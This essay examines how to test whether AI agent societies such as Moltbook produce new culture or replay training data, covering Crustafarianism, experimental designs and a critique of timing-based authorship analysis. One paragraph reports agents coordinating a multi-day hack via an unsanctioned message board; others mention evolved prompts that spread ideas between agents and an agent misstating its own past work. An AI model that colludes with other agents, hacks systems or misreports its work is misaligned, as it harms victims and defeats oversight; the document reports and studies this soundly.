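# How to test whether AI agent societies create new culture or re-enact their training data

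## Agent societies and the explanations of what they produce

Crustafarianism is a religion with a lobster god, five tenets and a scripture, and its texts come from AI agents. It appeared at the end of January 2026 on Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post and people may only read. According to headlines, the agents had started their own religion. Other readers saw a pastiche of science fiction or a joke by the agents' owners. Similar disagreements arise over other agent societies, which are groups of language-model agents that exchange messages or act in a shared environment over time. These societies have produced religions, slogans, governments and shared conventions. Each of these could be a product of the agents' interaction, a replay of something in the models' training text, or something that people introduced.

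*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of Moltbook's first nine days, January 28 to February 5, which covers 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in 3,790 topic communities. Fifty of those communities dealt with religion. The most notable was Crustafarianism, whose community had only 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about one in 900 posts on the site. The religion had a deity called "Lorb", a theology that describes consciousness as molting, and a kind of afterlife in which an agent's memory persists through backups of a configuration file.

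Much larger figures for Moltbook also circulate. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports 1.5 million registered accounts within four days, but registration meant little. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, and that a Wiz researcher said he had directed his own agent to register a million users.

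An agent that posted as Memeothy founded Crustafarianism. The agent's owner, rk on X, wrote on January 30 that it had designed the faith, built its website and written its theology overnight, and that the faith had 43 prophets by morning. Refresher's *Chatboti si na vlastnej sociálnej sieti založili svoje náboženstvo* reproduces the post. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander writes that the first 64 agents to join became prophets with the right to add verses. He also describes a rival faith, Emergence, whose founding agent spammed hundreds of posts with invitations to join.

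### Models, prompts, agents and memory

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the post is complete. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous collection of human writing and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit. Further training makes it follow instructions. The agents on Moltbook ran on finished models whose internal numbers no longer changed (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*), so nothing one agent wrote could alter the model behind another.

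A prompt is the text that a model receives. An agent is a model plus software that lets it plan and use tools. The software supplies a prompt, carries out the action that the model's output specifies (such as publishing a comment, running a program or opening a page), and puts the result into the next prompt. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent's memory consists of text notes that the software saves in files and pastes into later prompts.

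Many Moltbook agents used OpenClaw, a free program. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes two of its main parts. A file called SOUL.md holds the agent's personality, and a timer called the "heartbeat" wakes the agent every four hours or more to browse the site and perhaps post. A text that tells an agent who it is, like the one in SOUL.md, is called a persona. Personas are one kind of seed, meaning anything people put into a society at the start.

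Given this vocabulary, most of the tenets quoted in The Common Reader's *Moltbook* are about the software. "Memory is sacred" fits the saved files, "the heartbeat is prayer" fits the timer, and "context is consciousness" fits the prompt, since "context" is the usual word for the text available to a model.

Agents on a forum like this influence each other mainly when one agent's post enters another's prompt. Dhruv Batra, an AI researcher whom Kahn interviewed, thought it was unclear how much prompting lay behind particular posts. But Kahn adds that once one agent has posted about robot consciousness, the post is in the context of every agent that reads and answers it, and more posts on the subject follow.

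A model's prior is what it tends to produce, because of its training, before it interacts with any other agent. Given a prompt c, a model assigns a probability P(y | c) to every possible text y. If c contains the instructions and the persona but no messages from other agents, P(y | c) describes the prior under that prompt. When interaction adds messages m, the model produces texts with probability P(y | c, m). For a single post, whatever the other agents contributed must appear as a difference between these two distributions.

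Priors cover social life because so much human writing is about people dealing with people. Sects, constitutions, quarrels and forum threads all follow familiar patterns, and a model that predicts such text well has learned them. For example, a prophet finds disciples, the disciples write scripture, and somebody starts a schism. A familiar sequence of events or roles like this is called a script. Forum behaviour should be an especially easy script for models to reproduce. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* that Reddit is among the prime sources of training text, so models placed on a copy of Reddit should imitate Redditors unusually well.

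An experiment outside Moltbook suggests what else the prior contains. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) evolved prompts that make an agent spread an idea to other agents. A model rewrote a pool of candidate prompts over successive generations, and the researchers scored each candidate by how well it spread. The ideas ranged from whale conservation to the supremacy of one country. Largely regardless of the idea, the successful prompts drifted towards the same themes of consciousness, persistence, resonance and science-fiction role-play. The researchers think models may associate these themes with the spreading of ideas. Crustafarianism is also about consciousness and the persistence of memory, so it looks less like a local invention, although a shared theme is weak evidence about any particular text.

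### Interaction, replay or people

**Interaction produced it.** Zhang and colleagues make the boldest version of this claim, that the agents spontaneously developed in three to five days the institutions that took human societies millennia. They compare Crustafarianism with the sociologist Émile Durkheim's observation that collectives create belief systems to give themselves shared meaning. They also describe the agents as interacting without predefined roles. The site assigned no roles, but owners had often written personas for their agents.

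In his first post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander was among those who found the output creative. One agent, Pith, had described what it was like to switch underlying models. Alexander knew the safe bet was that this was play and confabulation, but wrote that "I never would have been able to confabulate something this creative". He thought the agents had begun forming "micronations and cultures" within twelve hours.

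A single model writing alone could produce a creative post, so creativity in one post is weak evidence for interaction. Alexander's second post on Astral Codex Ten gives a better example. An agent whose owner used it for Islamic prayer reminders had started commenting as a Muslim jurist. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, then borrowed the distinction in Islamic ethics between *ikhlas* and *riya* (roughly, sincerity and piety for show) and applied it to agents that post for approval. The idea seems to have passed from one identifiable agent to another and been put to a new use. Alexander knew of no other case like it, and he suspected that a messaging app made by Eudaemon_0's owner kept the borrowed idea permanently in the prompt.

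The reply statistics are evidence against a rich exchange. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments answered a post directly and only 4.1% of interacting pairs interacted in both directions. However, agents can pick up ideas by reading without replying, which reply counts don't measure.

**The models replayed scripts.** Simon Willison, a British software developer, described this role-play view to the *New York Times*. He said that one bot asks whether it is conscious, others answer, and they "just play out science fiction scenarios" that they know from training. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, likewise told Huamani that when an agent is told to post on Moltbook, the result will look "very much like a Reddit comment with AI tropes associated with it".

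Batra told Kahn that "we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo", and he could trace one such loop to his own work. In 2017 he and colleagues at Facebook trained chatbots to negotiate. The bots drifted into a shorthand, which newspapers reported as a secret machine language. That coverage is presumably in the training text of the models that later generated calls for private channels on Moltbook.

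Agent religion has a closer precedent than science fiction. Before Moltbook existed, chatbots in long conversations with human users had produced a vague faith of light, flames and awakening that observers call Spiralism. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, treats the divine Claw of Crustafarianism as a lobster-themed version of Spiralism.

Agents can role-play together. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats models as "chameleons" that enact whatever persona the context suggests, and on Moltbook other agents wrote much of that context. Mollick was describing this kind of shared role-play when he wrote that the site was "creating a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs" (reported by Dataconomy). The genre would then come from training and the particular plot from the agents' exchange.

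**People wrote it or asked for it.** Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told Huamani that the content was probably a mix of material written by humans, by AI, and by AI on topics that humans had chosen. The security hole Wiz found also let outsiders pose as any agent and edit any post. Li concluded from the timing of posts that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven.

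How much a religion on Moltbook reveals about agents depends heavily on what the owner typed. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that if the instruction was "start a religion", the result is "just order execution". He looked for real prompts and found four people or agents willing to talk about theirs, most of which were some variant of "be crazy" or "go viral". Four is a tiny sample, and the owners of the most striking agents may have had the best reasons to keep quiet. He judged the site as a whole "not too real yet" and doubted rk's claim that Crustafarianism had run without human guidance.

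At least one ingredient, the lobster, came from people, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of machine culture. Earlier in January 2026, OpenClaw was called Clawdbot and had a lobster theme. It was then called Moltbot, from which Moltbook takes its name.

### Why the transcript cannot decide

Consider the tenet "the heartbeat is prayer". An agent could have arrived at it after reading other agents' verses. A single model with a heartbeat setting in its prompt and a lobster-themed site in front of it could have written it at the first attempt. An owner could have asked for a religion about the life of an agent, or typed the line. Bayes' rule shows what reading the text is worth when the choice is between interaction and replay:

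odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | interaction) / P(text | replay)

When both explanations make the text about equally likely, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the odds barely change. The same applies when comparing either explanation with human authorship. More transcripts of the same sort do not help, because each multiplies the odds by another number close to one.

Research teams with thousands of posts have not settled what produced them. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports clusters of posts with keywords such as "infinite context, eternal prompt, amen", and suggests that they reflect templates from prompts or an emergent form of coordination, "possibly both". Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether the agents coordinated around shared beliefs or reproduced patterns from training. Their figures for social phenomena, including religion, come from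 keyword matching, which cannot show what caused a post. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 argues that people who see emergence in these texts are reading it into them. That may be right, but the texts do not establish it either.

Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that he had his own agent take part and that its comments resembled all the others. This is decent evidence that people had not typed everything by hand, but it doesn't show whether the agents were influencing one another or replaying their training data. Most agents on the site ran on the same family of models, so they would sound alike either way. When he asked the agent whether its posts were genuine or imitation, it answered that they were probably "some mixture", but that answer came from the same model and is not independent evidence. Agents' reports about their own past are also unreliable. In a post about a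 new workflow, one agent claimed to have spent weeks debating software architecture. Alexander objects that agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks at the time and that none could think about such a problem for so long.

The answer has practical consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, counted about 1,200 agents using the board. Anyone who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know whether to change the contact between agents, the models or the instructions.

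To separate the explanations, an investigator has to change one ingredient and see whether the result survives. The investigator first decides what would count as new, because every religion resembles some earlier one. The next step is to find out what people wrote or prompted, then remove the personas, world lore and framing prompts, which also went into earlier societies such as the simulated town Smallville and Project Sid. A no-interaction baseline shows the model's prior directly by running the same agents with the same prompts and number of model calls but no contact. Training text offers less guidance about the right answer when agents form conventions about arbitrary names, though researchers dispute whether models simply recognise the naming game. In a counterfactual environment, the familiar human institution is a bad solution, so agents that copy it do worse. Repeating a society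 many times shows whether its history could have gone differently, and swapping the model or its training data shows how much of the outcome depends on the model. Finally, the investigator can search the training data for precedents and measure how much of the output text is new.

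## Deciding what would count as new culture

People who call an agent religion "emergent culture" may mean that contact between the agents produced it, that it spread and lasted, or that nobody had thought of it before. Readers easily take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others. Before running an experiment, an investigator needs to separate the claims and state what result would refute each one.

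### What "emergence" and "culture" mean

In research on complex systems, "emergence" describes how order arises, and the order need not be new. A 2025 dispute was partly about this distinction. In an experiment with language models, agents met in random pairs and earned points for choosing the same name, and whole groups came to share one. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objected that this could be a "mirroring of model training data". The experimenters responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), first defining their terms. They said emergence occurs when "purely local interactions" lead to coordinated behaviour across the whole population without a central institution arranging it. They defined a convention as the outcome that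 everyone in a community expects where two or more actions would have served equally well.

Neither definition requires a new idea. In one version of the prompt, the agents choose between the letters F and J. If every agent ends up choosing F and nobody told them to, the group has an emergent convention, even though F was in the prompt from the start and the agents added only their agreement on it.

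The definition is strict about what the agents can see. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that other researchers also speak of emergence when subjects earn a reward for agreement across the whole group or see a display of what the group is doing. Such setups can't show that local incentives were enough to produce agreement. A forum with public vote counts therefore falls outside the strict definition.

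In everyday speech, saying that something emerged from a society of models usually means that it was not already in the model. Barrie and Törnberg want to see something closer to this. They suggest testing agents on a game that the model has definitely never encountered, but admit that inventing one would be difficult, because it would need to have no precedent and still reveal something interesting about human behaviour. Agents that all choose F could meet the technical definition of emergence without meeting the everyday one.

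An investigator can ask how probable a text was under the model's prior. Taken literally, "not already in the model" is no use as a test, because a model gives practically every text some probability above zero, and in that sense every possible religion is already there. A scripture that a lone agent writes in one attempt out of three is a very different case from one it would write once in a billion attempts.

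"Culture" doesn't require novelty either, at least among biologists. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) reviewed how researchers on humans and other animals use the term. Culture does require social learning, meaning that individuals acquire a behaviour from others, so an innovation that disappears with the individual who made it isn't culture. Meerkat pups, for example, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, and this tradition is the meerkats' own even though experimenters introduced the food.

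Cumulative culture is a stronger notion. For this Mesoudi and Thornton require four things:

- a behaviour changes, through individual problem-solving, collective learning or even a copying error;
- others learn the changed behaviour socially;
- the change improves performance on some measure;
- these steps repeat, so that improvements build on one another.

A behavior can be culture without meeting all of these conditions. The meerkats' egg-eating fails the last condition because the meerkats never refined it. Fashions in first names fail the third because names spread and fade about as random drift would predict, and no name benefits its bearers more than another.

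### Five claims that can fail

An assertion that agents have created new culture can contain any of the following claims.

1. The contact claim: contact between the agents changed the outcome. It fails if the thing appears about as often in a no-interaction baseline.
2. The transmission claim: agents learned it from one another and kept it. It fails if agents that never encountered it come up with it at the same rate, or if it vanishes once its first users are gone.
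3. The history claim: a different course of events would have led to a different outcome. It fails if repeated runs end in the same place whatever happened early on.
4. The novelty claim: the thing has no close precedent in the training text. It fails if someone finds one there.
5. The function claim: it does something for the group. It fails if the group does just as well without it, on a measure chosen in advance.

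For the contact claim, let O be the outcome, such as "at least half the agents profess the same religion". The study should estimate P(O | contact) − P(O | no contact). A small study that finds no significant difference does not refute the claim, because its margin of error may be wide enough to hide a large effect. To refute the claim, a study must be precise enough to rule out any difference that people would care about. The difference can be negative, since contact may make agents more alike and suppress things they would have produced alone.

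To test transmission, an investigator has to remove the founders. Mesoudi and Thornton describe an experiment that did this with homing pigeons. A single bird learned a route over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, for five "generations". These chains of birds developed shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs that had flown just as often. An investigator can do the same with agents by replacing them one at a time with copies that have empty memories.

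It can be hard to tell whether software agents have "kept" something. An owner's program may paste a line into an agent's prompt at every call, so the line persists without any agent learning it. Shared documents are harder to judge, because people also store culture in books and it seems unfair to disqualify agents for using files. A reasonable rule is that a stored text counts as kept if later agents read it and act on it when they could have ignored it.

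The history claim is that an early event, such as which of two slogans an agent posted first, changed how the society later developed. This is easy to confuse with random variation. Software picks each word of a model's output partly at random, so two runs will differ even if early events had no lasting effect.

A single document can refute the novelty claim, but a search that finds nothing can't prove it. It also matters whom the idea is supposed to be new to. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2004) distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden would call the girl creative, unless someone had steered the conversation and introduced the key ideas. A large language model was almost certainly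 trained on *Macbeth*, and its owner's prompt may do the steering. The novelty claim is therefore about whether an idea is new relative to the training text. A matching passage in an unpublished, undigitised diary would show that the idea was not new in history, but it would not refute the claim.

Whether something has a function depends on what the investigator compares it with. The right comparison for a convention is a group without one, because driving on the left works as well for a country as driving on the right, and either is much better than no rule. The investigator also needs to measure benefit separately from popularity. The prompts that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved were good at spreading from agent to agent, but this doesn't show whether they helped the agents that received them. Mesoudi and Thornton similarly point out that a harmful practice can spread among people because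 it is more visible than a better one.

Readers can sort published claims this way before looking at the data. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, agents in a grid world gather energy, reproduce, die, and leave behind texts that later agents can read and modify. The study reports cooperative norms, attempts at governance and "branching artifact lineages consistent with cumulative cultural processes". Texts that outlast their writers are relevant to transmission. The study also traces differences between runs to particular innovations, which is a history claim. An explanation found afterwards is weaker than one tested by changing the innovation and running the society again.

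*TerraLingua* defines open-endedness as the sustained production of new structures, together with the retention and elaboration of old ones, so that "the space of realized forms expands over time". A structure is new in this sense if the society has not produced it before. A group of agents that reproduced the history of human institutions, one per day, would keep producing new structures by this standard, but none of them would support the novelty claim.

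### Whether recombined material can be new

One can argue that nothing agents produce is ever new, because they can only recombine what people wrote, however long they talk. A model's abilities come from human text. If all the agents run on one model, they all draw on the same material, and the model does not change while they talk. On this view, any message one agent sends could also have come from the receiving agent's model.

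The usual reply is that humans also make culture by rearranging existing material. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that innovations come mainly from luck, recombination and small improvements, and that the lone genius is mostly a story told afterwards. At least 22 people had built incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Gutenberg's main contribution was to popularise techniques that already existed, so a rule that excludes rearranged material would exclude the printing press. Mesoudi and Thornton also cite an analysis by Youn and colleagues in which patents that combine two or more earlier patents became much more common after 1870 than those that do not.

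The reply that rearranging existing material can produce something new may be right, but it sets too low a standard for novelty. Every text rearranges existing words, so if rearrangement were enough, every output would count as new and the claim of novelty would be meaningless.

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had not joined before, as in Shakespeare's image of sleep as a knitter. Exploratory creativity produces something new within the rules of an established style, as a competent writer of limericks does. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's example is the chemist Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring when chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms.

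By this scheme, Crustafarianism looks both combinational, because it combines a lobster, saved files and a scripture, and exploratory, because it adds tenets in a familiar format. A transformational agent religion would have to break a rule of the genre, such as the rule in human religions that a member is an individual. Agents might found a church in which membership belongs to a memory file, so that any agent that loads the file becomes the same member. Science fiction may already contain this idea, but an investigator would at least know what to search for.

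However, the scheme does not work as a measure. Boden says there is no clear-cut line between exploring a style and transforming it, because any rule change, however trivial, makes something new possible. She also requires a combination to have a point. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she compares joining ideas at random to "shaking marbles in a bag" and says we value the result only if some intelligible link connects the ideas. That rules out gibberish, but people can find a link between almost any two ideas if they look for one afterwards.

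A claim that agents combined existing elements into something new can be tested if the investigator writes down the combination beforehand and searches the training text for it. Only finding the elements together would then refute the claim. The investigator also has to fix the level of detail in advance, because a description that is too broad or too narrow makes the result uninformative. "A religion with an animal god" has endless precedents, while a religion whose lobster god has a particular four-letter name may have none.

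### What a group adds to one model

In 2009 Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest kind for computers. Programs could join ideas "until kingdom come", but they lacked the knowledge of the world needed to pick out the interesting results. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of that knowledge, so a single model can now produce apt combinations, and one that appears in an agent society may not be due to the society.

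In human groups, recombination depends on people knowing different things. Muthukrishna and Henrich write that new ideas arise "where previously isolated ideas meet". They also attribute simultaneous discoveries to recombination, by people who have met the same ideas and put them together independently. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus and Robert Chambers, both had travelled among islands, and both arrived at natural selection. Copies of one model are a far more extreme case, since they were trained on the same data. If forty agents start writing about molting and consciousness in the same week, each may have reached the topic independently, as Darwin and Wallace reached natural selection, rather than picked it up from another agent.

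Agents on the same model differ only in their prompts, which suggests a test for group recombination. Suppose one agent has met element A and another has met element B, and the combination AB then turns up. If contact mattered, AB should be rare among agents that have only A or only B, and common among agents that have A and receive a message containing B:

P(AB | A) and P(AB | B) are low, while P(AB | A, message with B) is high.

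The investigator should then put A and B into the prompt of a single agent. If that agent combines them immediately, the society supplied A and B and one model combined them. Supplying them is still a contribution, and on Muthukrishna and Henrich's account it is much of what human societies do. But a claim that the group worked something out together needs more evidence. One candidate is what Mesoudi and Thornton call functional dependence, where each step is useful only because of the step before, as calculus needs arithmetic. Even then, a lone agent that rereads its own notes might take the same steps in the same number of calls.

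A simple model by Henrich, which Muthukrishna and Henrich describe, shows why a large number of agents may not help. Let z be the skill of the best practitioner. N learners copy that practitioner, fall short by α on average, and vary around this average with a spread β. The next generation copies the best of them. For the distribution that Henrich used (the Gumbel distribution), the expected skill of that best learner is

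z − α + β ln N,

so skill grows from one generation to the next only if β ln N is greater than α. Agents that copy a file word for word have α = 0 and β = 0, which means that they preserve it perfectly and never improve it, however many they are. Agents that rewrite the file do vary. But the formula assumes that learners err independently, and copies of one model probably tend to make the same changes. A thousand of them may be worth only a handful of independent learners.

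Agents are easier than people to test for whether an individual could invent a behaviour alone. Boyd and Richerson, two founders of the field, held that cumulative culture yields behaviours that no single human could invent alone. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that nobody can test this properly, because participants have already absorbed culture and no experiment can keep a person isolated for a lifetime. With agents, an investigator can start a fresh copy that knows nothing of the society, repeat the test thousands of times if necessary, and count how often the copy invents the behaviour by itself. The copy has still learned from much of what humans wrote, so the count shows what the society added to the model but not whether the behaviour goes beyond the training data.

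### People who have read social science

Barrie and Törnberg end their critique by pointing out that humans also absorb research about humans, which counts against a simple reading of the critique. They cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who considered it a basic condition of social science that its concepts can enter the practices they describe and change them. Giddens (1984) used the term "double hermeneutic" for the two-way relation between researchers' concepts and those of the people they study. As an experimental example, Barrie and Törnberg note that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games, which they call "a human form of 'data leakage'".

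The example is weaker than they make it sound. The study they cite, Carter and Irons (1991), *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, used an ultimatum game, which is not a coordination game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Purely self-interested players would settle on $9.99 and one cent. Economics students did come closer to this prediction than others, but they may have been like that before they studied economics. According to Frey and Meier (2003), Carter and Irons concluded that "economists are born, not made", which would mean that the theory did not leak from the students' lectures into their play.

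Other evidence does suggest that learning the theory changes behaviour. Ifcher and Zarghamee found that even brief exposure to standard economic assumptions moved people towards self-interest. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. When the students could first promise each other to cooperate, the difference nearly disappeared, with rates of 28.6% and 25.9%, even though nobody could enforce the promises.

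Knowing how a game usually goes is not enough to predict how it will go among people who can talk. People also still have culture when they know its precedents, just as a couple who have read an anthropology of weddings can still have a wedding. The same should hold for agents. Showing that a model was trained on texts about sects refutes the claim that a sect following the usual pattern is new, but the contact and transmission claims still need to be tested separately.

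The comparison is limited because there is no obvious control group of untrained agents. Researchers can compare economics majors with students who never took the subject, but a model that has never read about human society would converse poorly.

### A worked example: the lamp ritual

In an invented example, twelve agents running on the same model take turns looking after a public archive. After each shift, the software clears the agent's memory, and only a shared logbook remains. One day an agent writes "I set down the lamp" above its list of unfinished tasks, and the next agent begins with "I take up the lamp". Within a week, all twelve agents are using these phrases to hand over shifts, although none of their prompts mentions lamps.

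After seeing the ritual once, the investigators define it in writing as a formula for giving up a duty, a formula for accepting it, and the transfer of that duty between the two agents. They then run the society twenty more times from the start.

The contact claim holds because the ritual appears in 14 of the 20 societies but in only 3 of the 20 groups of isolated agents, who each read only their own earlier log entries.

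**Transmission.** The transmission claim also holds. In the 14 societies, the investigators replace the agents one by one until no founder remains, and the ritual survives in 12. When they repeat the replacement but hide the lamp lines from newcomers, the ritual restarts in only one.

Of the 20 societies, 14 develop the ritual, and 13 of those use a lamp as the image. In ten further runs, the investigators plant the line "I hand over the key" in the first shift, and nine of these societies drift back to the lamp. The history claim therefore fails for the choice of image. Whether a society develops the ritual at all might still depend on early events, but the planted line does not test that.

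**Novelty.** A search of the training text finds naval watch-keeping, where one officer says "I relieve you" and the other replies "I stand relieved". This fits the definition, so the novelty claim fails. The search finds no document that connects a lamp with the clearing of an agent's memory, so the claim would pass if the investigators redefined the ritual to require that connection. But changing the definition after seeing the search results would let them choose the outcome of the test.

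The chosen measure of function is the share of tasks lost between shifts. It is 4% with the full ritual, 4% when the software deletes the lamp lines but leaves the task lists, and 19% without the lists. On this measure, only the task lists help the group.

The lamp ritual is therefore culture in the same sense as a fashionable first name. The agents learn it from one another and keep it up after its founders have gone, though it has no measurable function and the same model would probably produce it again in another run.

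## Finding out what people wrote or prompted

In the lamp example, the investigators had written every prompt and knew that none mentioned lamps. Researchers studying a public site like Moltbook see only the posts. Before asking whether agents developed a religion together, they have to find out whether an owner wrote the religious posts or asked an agent for them.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li concluded from the timing of posts that people drove nearly all the viral stories. The paper covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, but other researchers could use the method wherever agents run on a timer.

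### Reading authorship from posting times

If an owner leaves an agent alone, its heartbeat, which runs every four hours, should space its posts fairly evenly. An owner who types "post about consciousness now" adds a post at an arbitrary time and makes the spacing less even. Agents can also wake when another account mentions them, but this mostly produces comments, so Li used only the times of posts.

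For each account with at least five posts, Li listed the gaps between consecutive posts, dropped gaps of under a second as duplicates, and calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average four hours, but their CoV is about 1.3. Li sorted the accounts as follows.

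| CoV | Class | Accounts | Share | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | very regular | 584 | 5.9% | autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | regular | 926 | 9.4% | autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% | unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% | human-influenced |
| above 2.0 | very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% | human-influenced |

This classifies 15.3% of the accounts with enough posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 82% of accounts on the site had too few posts to classify. *Let There Be Claws* reports that the median account was visibly active for only 2.48 minutes, so timing can reveal little about most accounts.

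The shares also depend on the counting rules. Five days earlier, Li had published a version that required only three posts and covered a shorter period. In that version, 26.5% of accounts fell in the autonomous classes and 36.8% in the human-influenced ones.

### Irregular agents and regular owners

An agent can post irregularly without anyone touching it. Suppose it wakes on schedule and publishes a post with probability p each time. The gaps then follow a geometric distribution, for which

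CoV = √(1 − p).

The agent's CoV falls below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three quarters of its heartbeats. If it posts at half of them, its CoV is 0.71 and it counts as mixed.

A change of schedule can push the CoV above 1. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the site shortened the heartbeat from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of the period Li studied. An agent that posted at every heartbeat for two days before the change and two days after it would have a CoV of about 1.2, so Li's scheme would class it as human-influenced even though it had kept to its schedule.

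Zerhoudi and colleagues also looked at the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March. They classed 99 of them as irregular, yet the typical gap between actions was under four minutes. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type. Zerhoudi's team counted comments as well as posts and set their cut-off at 0.7, so their numbers don't translate directly into Li's classes.

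*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) argues, in reply to Li, that irregular posting doesn't prove a human author. Lewis accepts that posting at regular intervals points to automation, but also looks for replies that come too fast for a person to have typed. One agent, void_watcher, answered three comments about three minutes after they appeared. Its replies were all different and went out within 1.1 seconds. Nobody could have prepared them before the comments existed or typed them in that time. This is good evidence that a program wrote the replies, but the owner may still have told it what to argue.

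The same problem affects accounts that post at regular intervals. An owner can write "preach the faith of the Claw" into an agent's personality file, and the agent will preach on schedule without further input. Li acknowledges that owners can have promotional material posted at heartbeat intervals. Researchers can at best use timing to tell when somebody intervened, not who chose the subject.

Li tested the classification against other signs of human involvement. In the earlier version, irregular accounts scored higher for promotional and task-like language, and their owners more often had X accounts with no followers (28.5% of the most irregular against 18.3% of the most regular). Both associations disappeared in the larger dataset. Li suggests that timing, content and ownership reflect separate kinds of human influence. That may be true, but it leaves an outage as the main evidence for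 the classification.

### The outage

According to Li, a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and the site then reset every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people operate the irregular accounts.

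There are several problems with this.

- The 36.9% comes from the earlier version. Under the later classification, the overall share is 54.8%.
- Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% in the three days after the restart, and explains that heartbeat agents came back before their owners did. Elsewhere the paper has human-influenced agents returning first. If either order counts as confirmation, the outage doesn't test anything.
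- The outage creates irregularity by itself. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of about 1.4. Li describes no correction for this, so even a clockwork agent could look human-influenced once it came back.
- The dates don't fit. Li has the site going down at 17:35 UTC on January 31 and returning at 13:25 on February 3, which is almost 68 hours. Lewis quotes posts from February 1 and 2, and Li's own figures include 101 comments by the busiest accounts on February 2.

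An outage could still be a good natural experiment elsewhere. The investigator would need the server's record of when the outage began and ended, a prediction written down beforehand, and a classification based only on posts made before the outage.

### Tracing a theme to its first author

Li also traced six viral themes. For each one, Li used a list of keywords to find the earliest matching post or comment, looked up the timing class of the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart. Li classed a theme as "likely human-seeded" if its first author had a CoV above 1 or if its share of content fell by more than half.

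| Theme | First author | Share before and after | Fall | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | 2.5-fold | human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | 2.9-fold | human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | irregular | not given | 2.5-fold | human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | mixed | 0.43% to 0.06% | 7.2-fold | human-seeded |
| "My human" | unclassified | 17.2% to 4.4% | 3.9-fold | suggested by the platform |
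| Secret languages | unclassified | 0.75% to 0.48% | 1.6-fold | mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but such accounts make up only 15.3% of classified accounts. If the four classified first authors had been picked at random, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of them was autonomous.

The declines are hard to interpret too. Agents often wrote about "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, because they suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". Yet this theme declined more than Crustafarianism did, so a decline after the restart doesn't show that owners had been keeping a theme going. Promotional posts also rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of the total, which reduced the share left for other posts.

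Li sometimes judges individual posts by their style. The earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which Li considers more consistent with careful human composition, but language models often write posts like that too. The author was probably an agent called Dominus, judging by a title that Lewis cites, "Error Correction is Everywhere". That account once published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so software was sending its comments, though it may not have written them.

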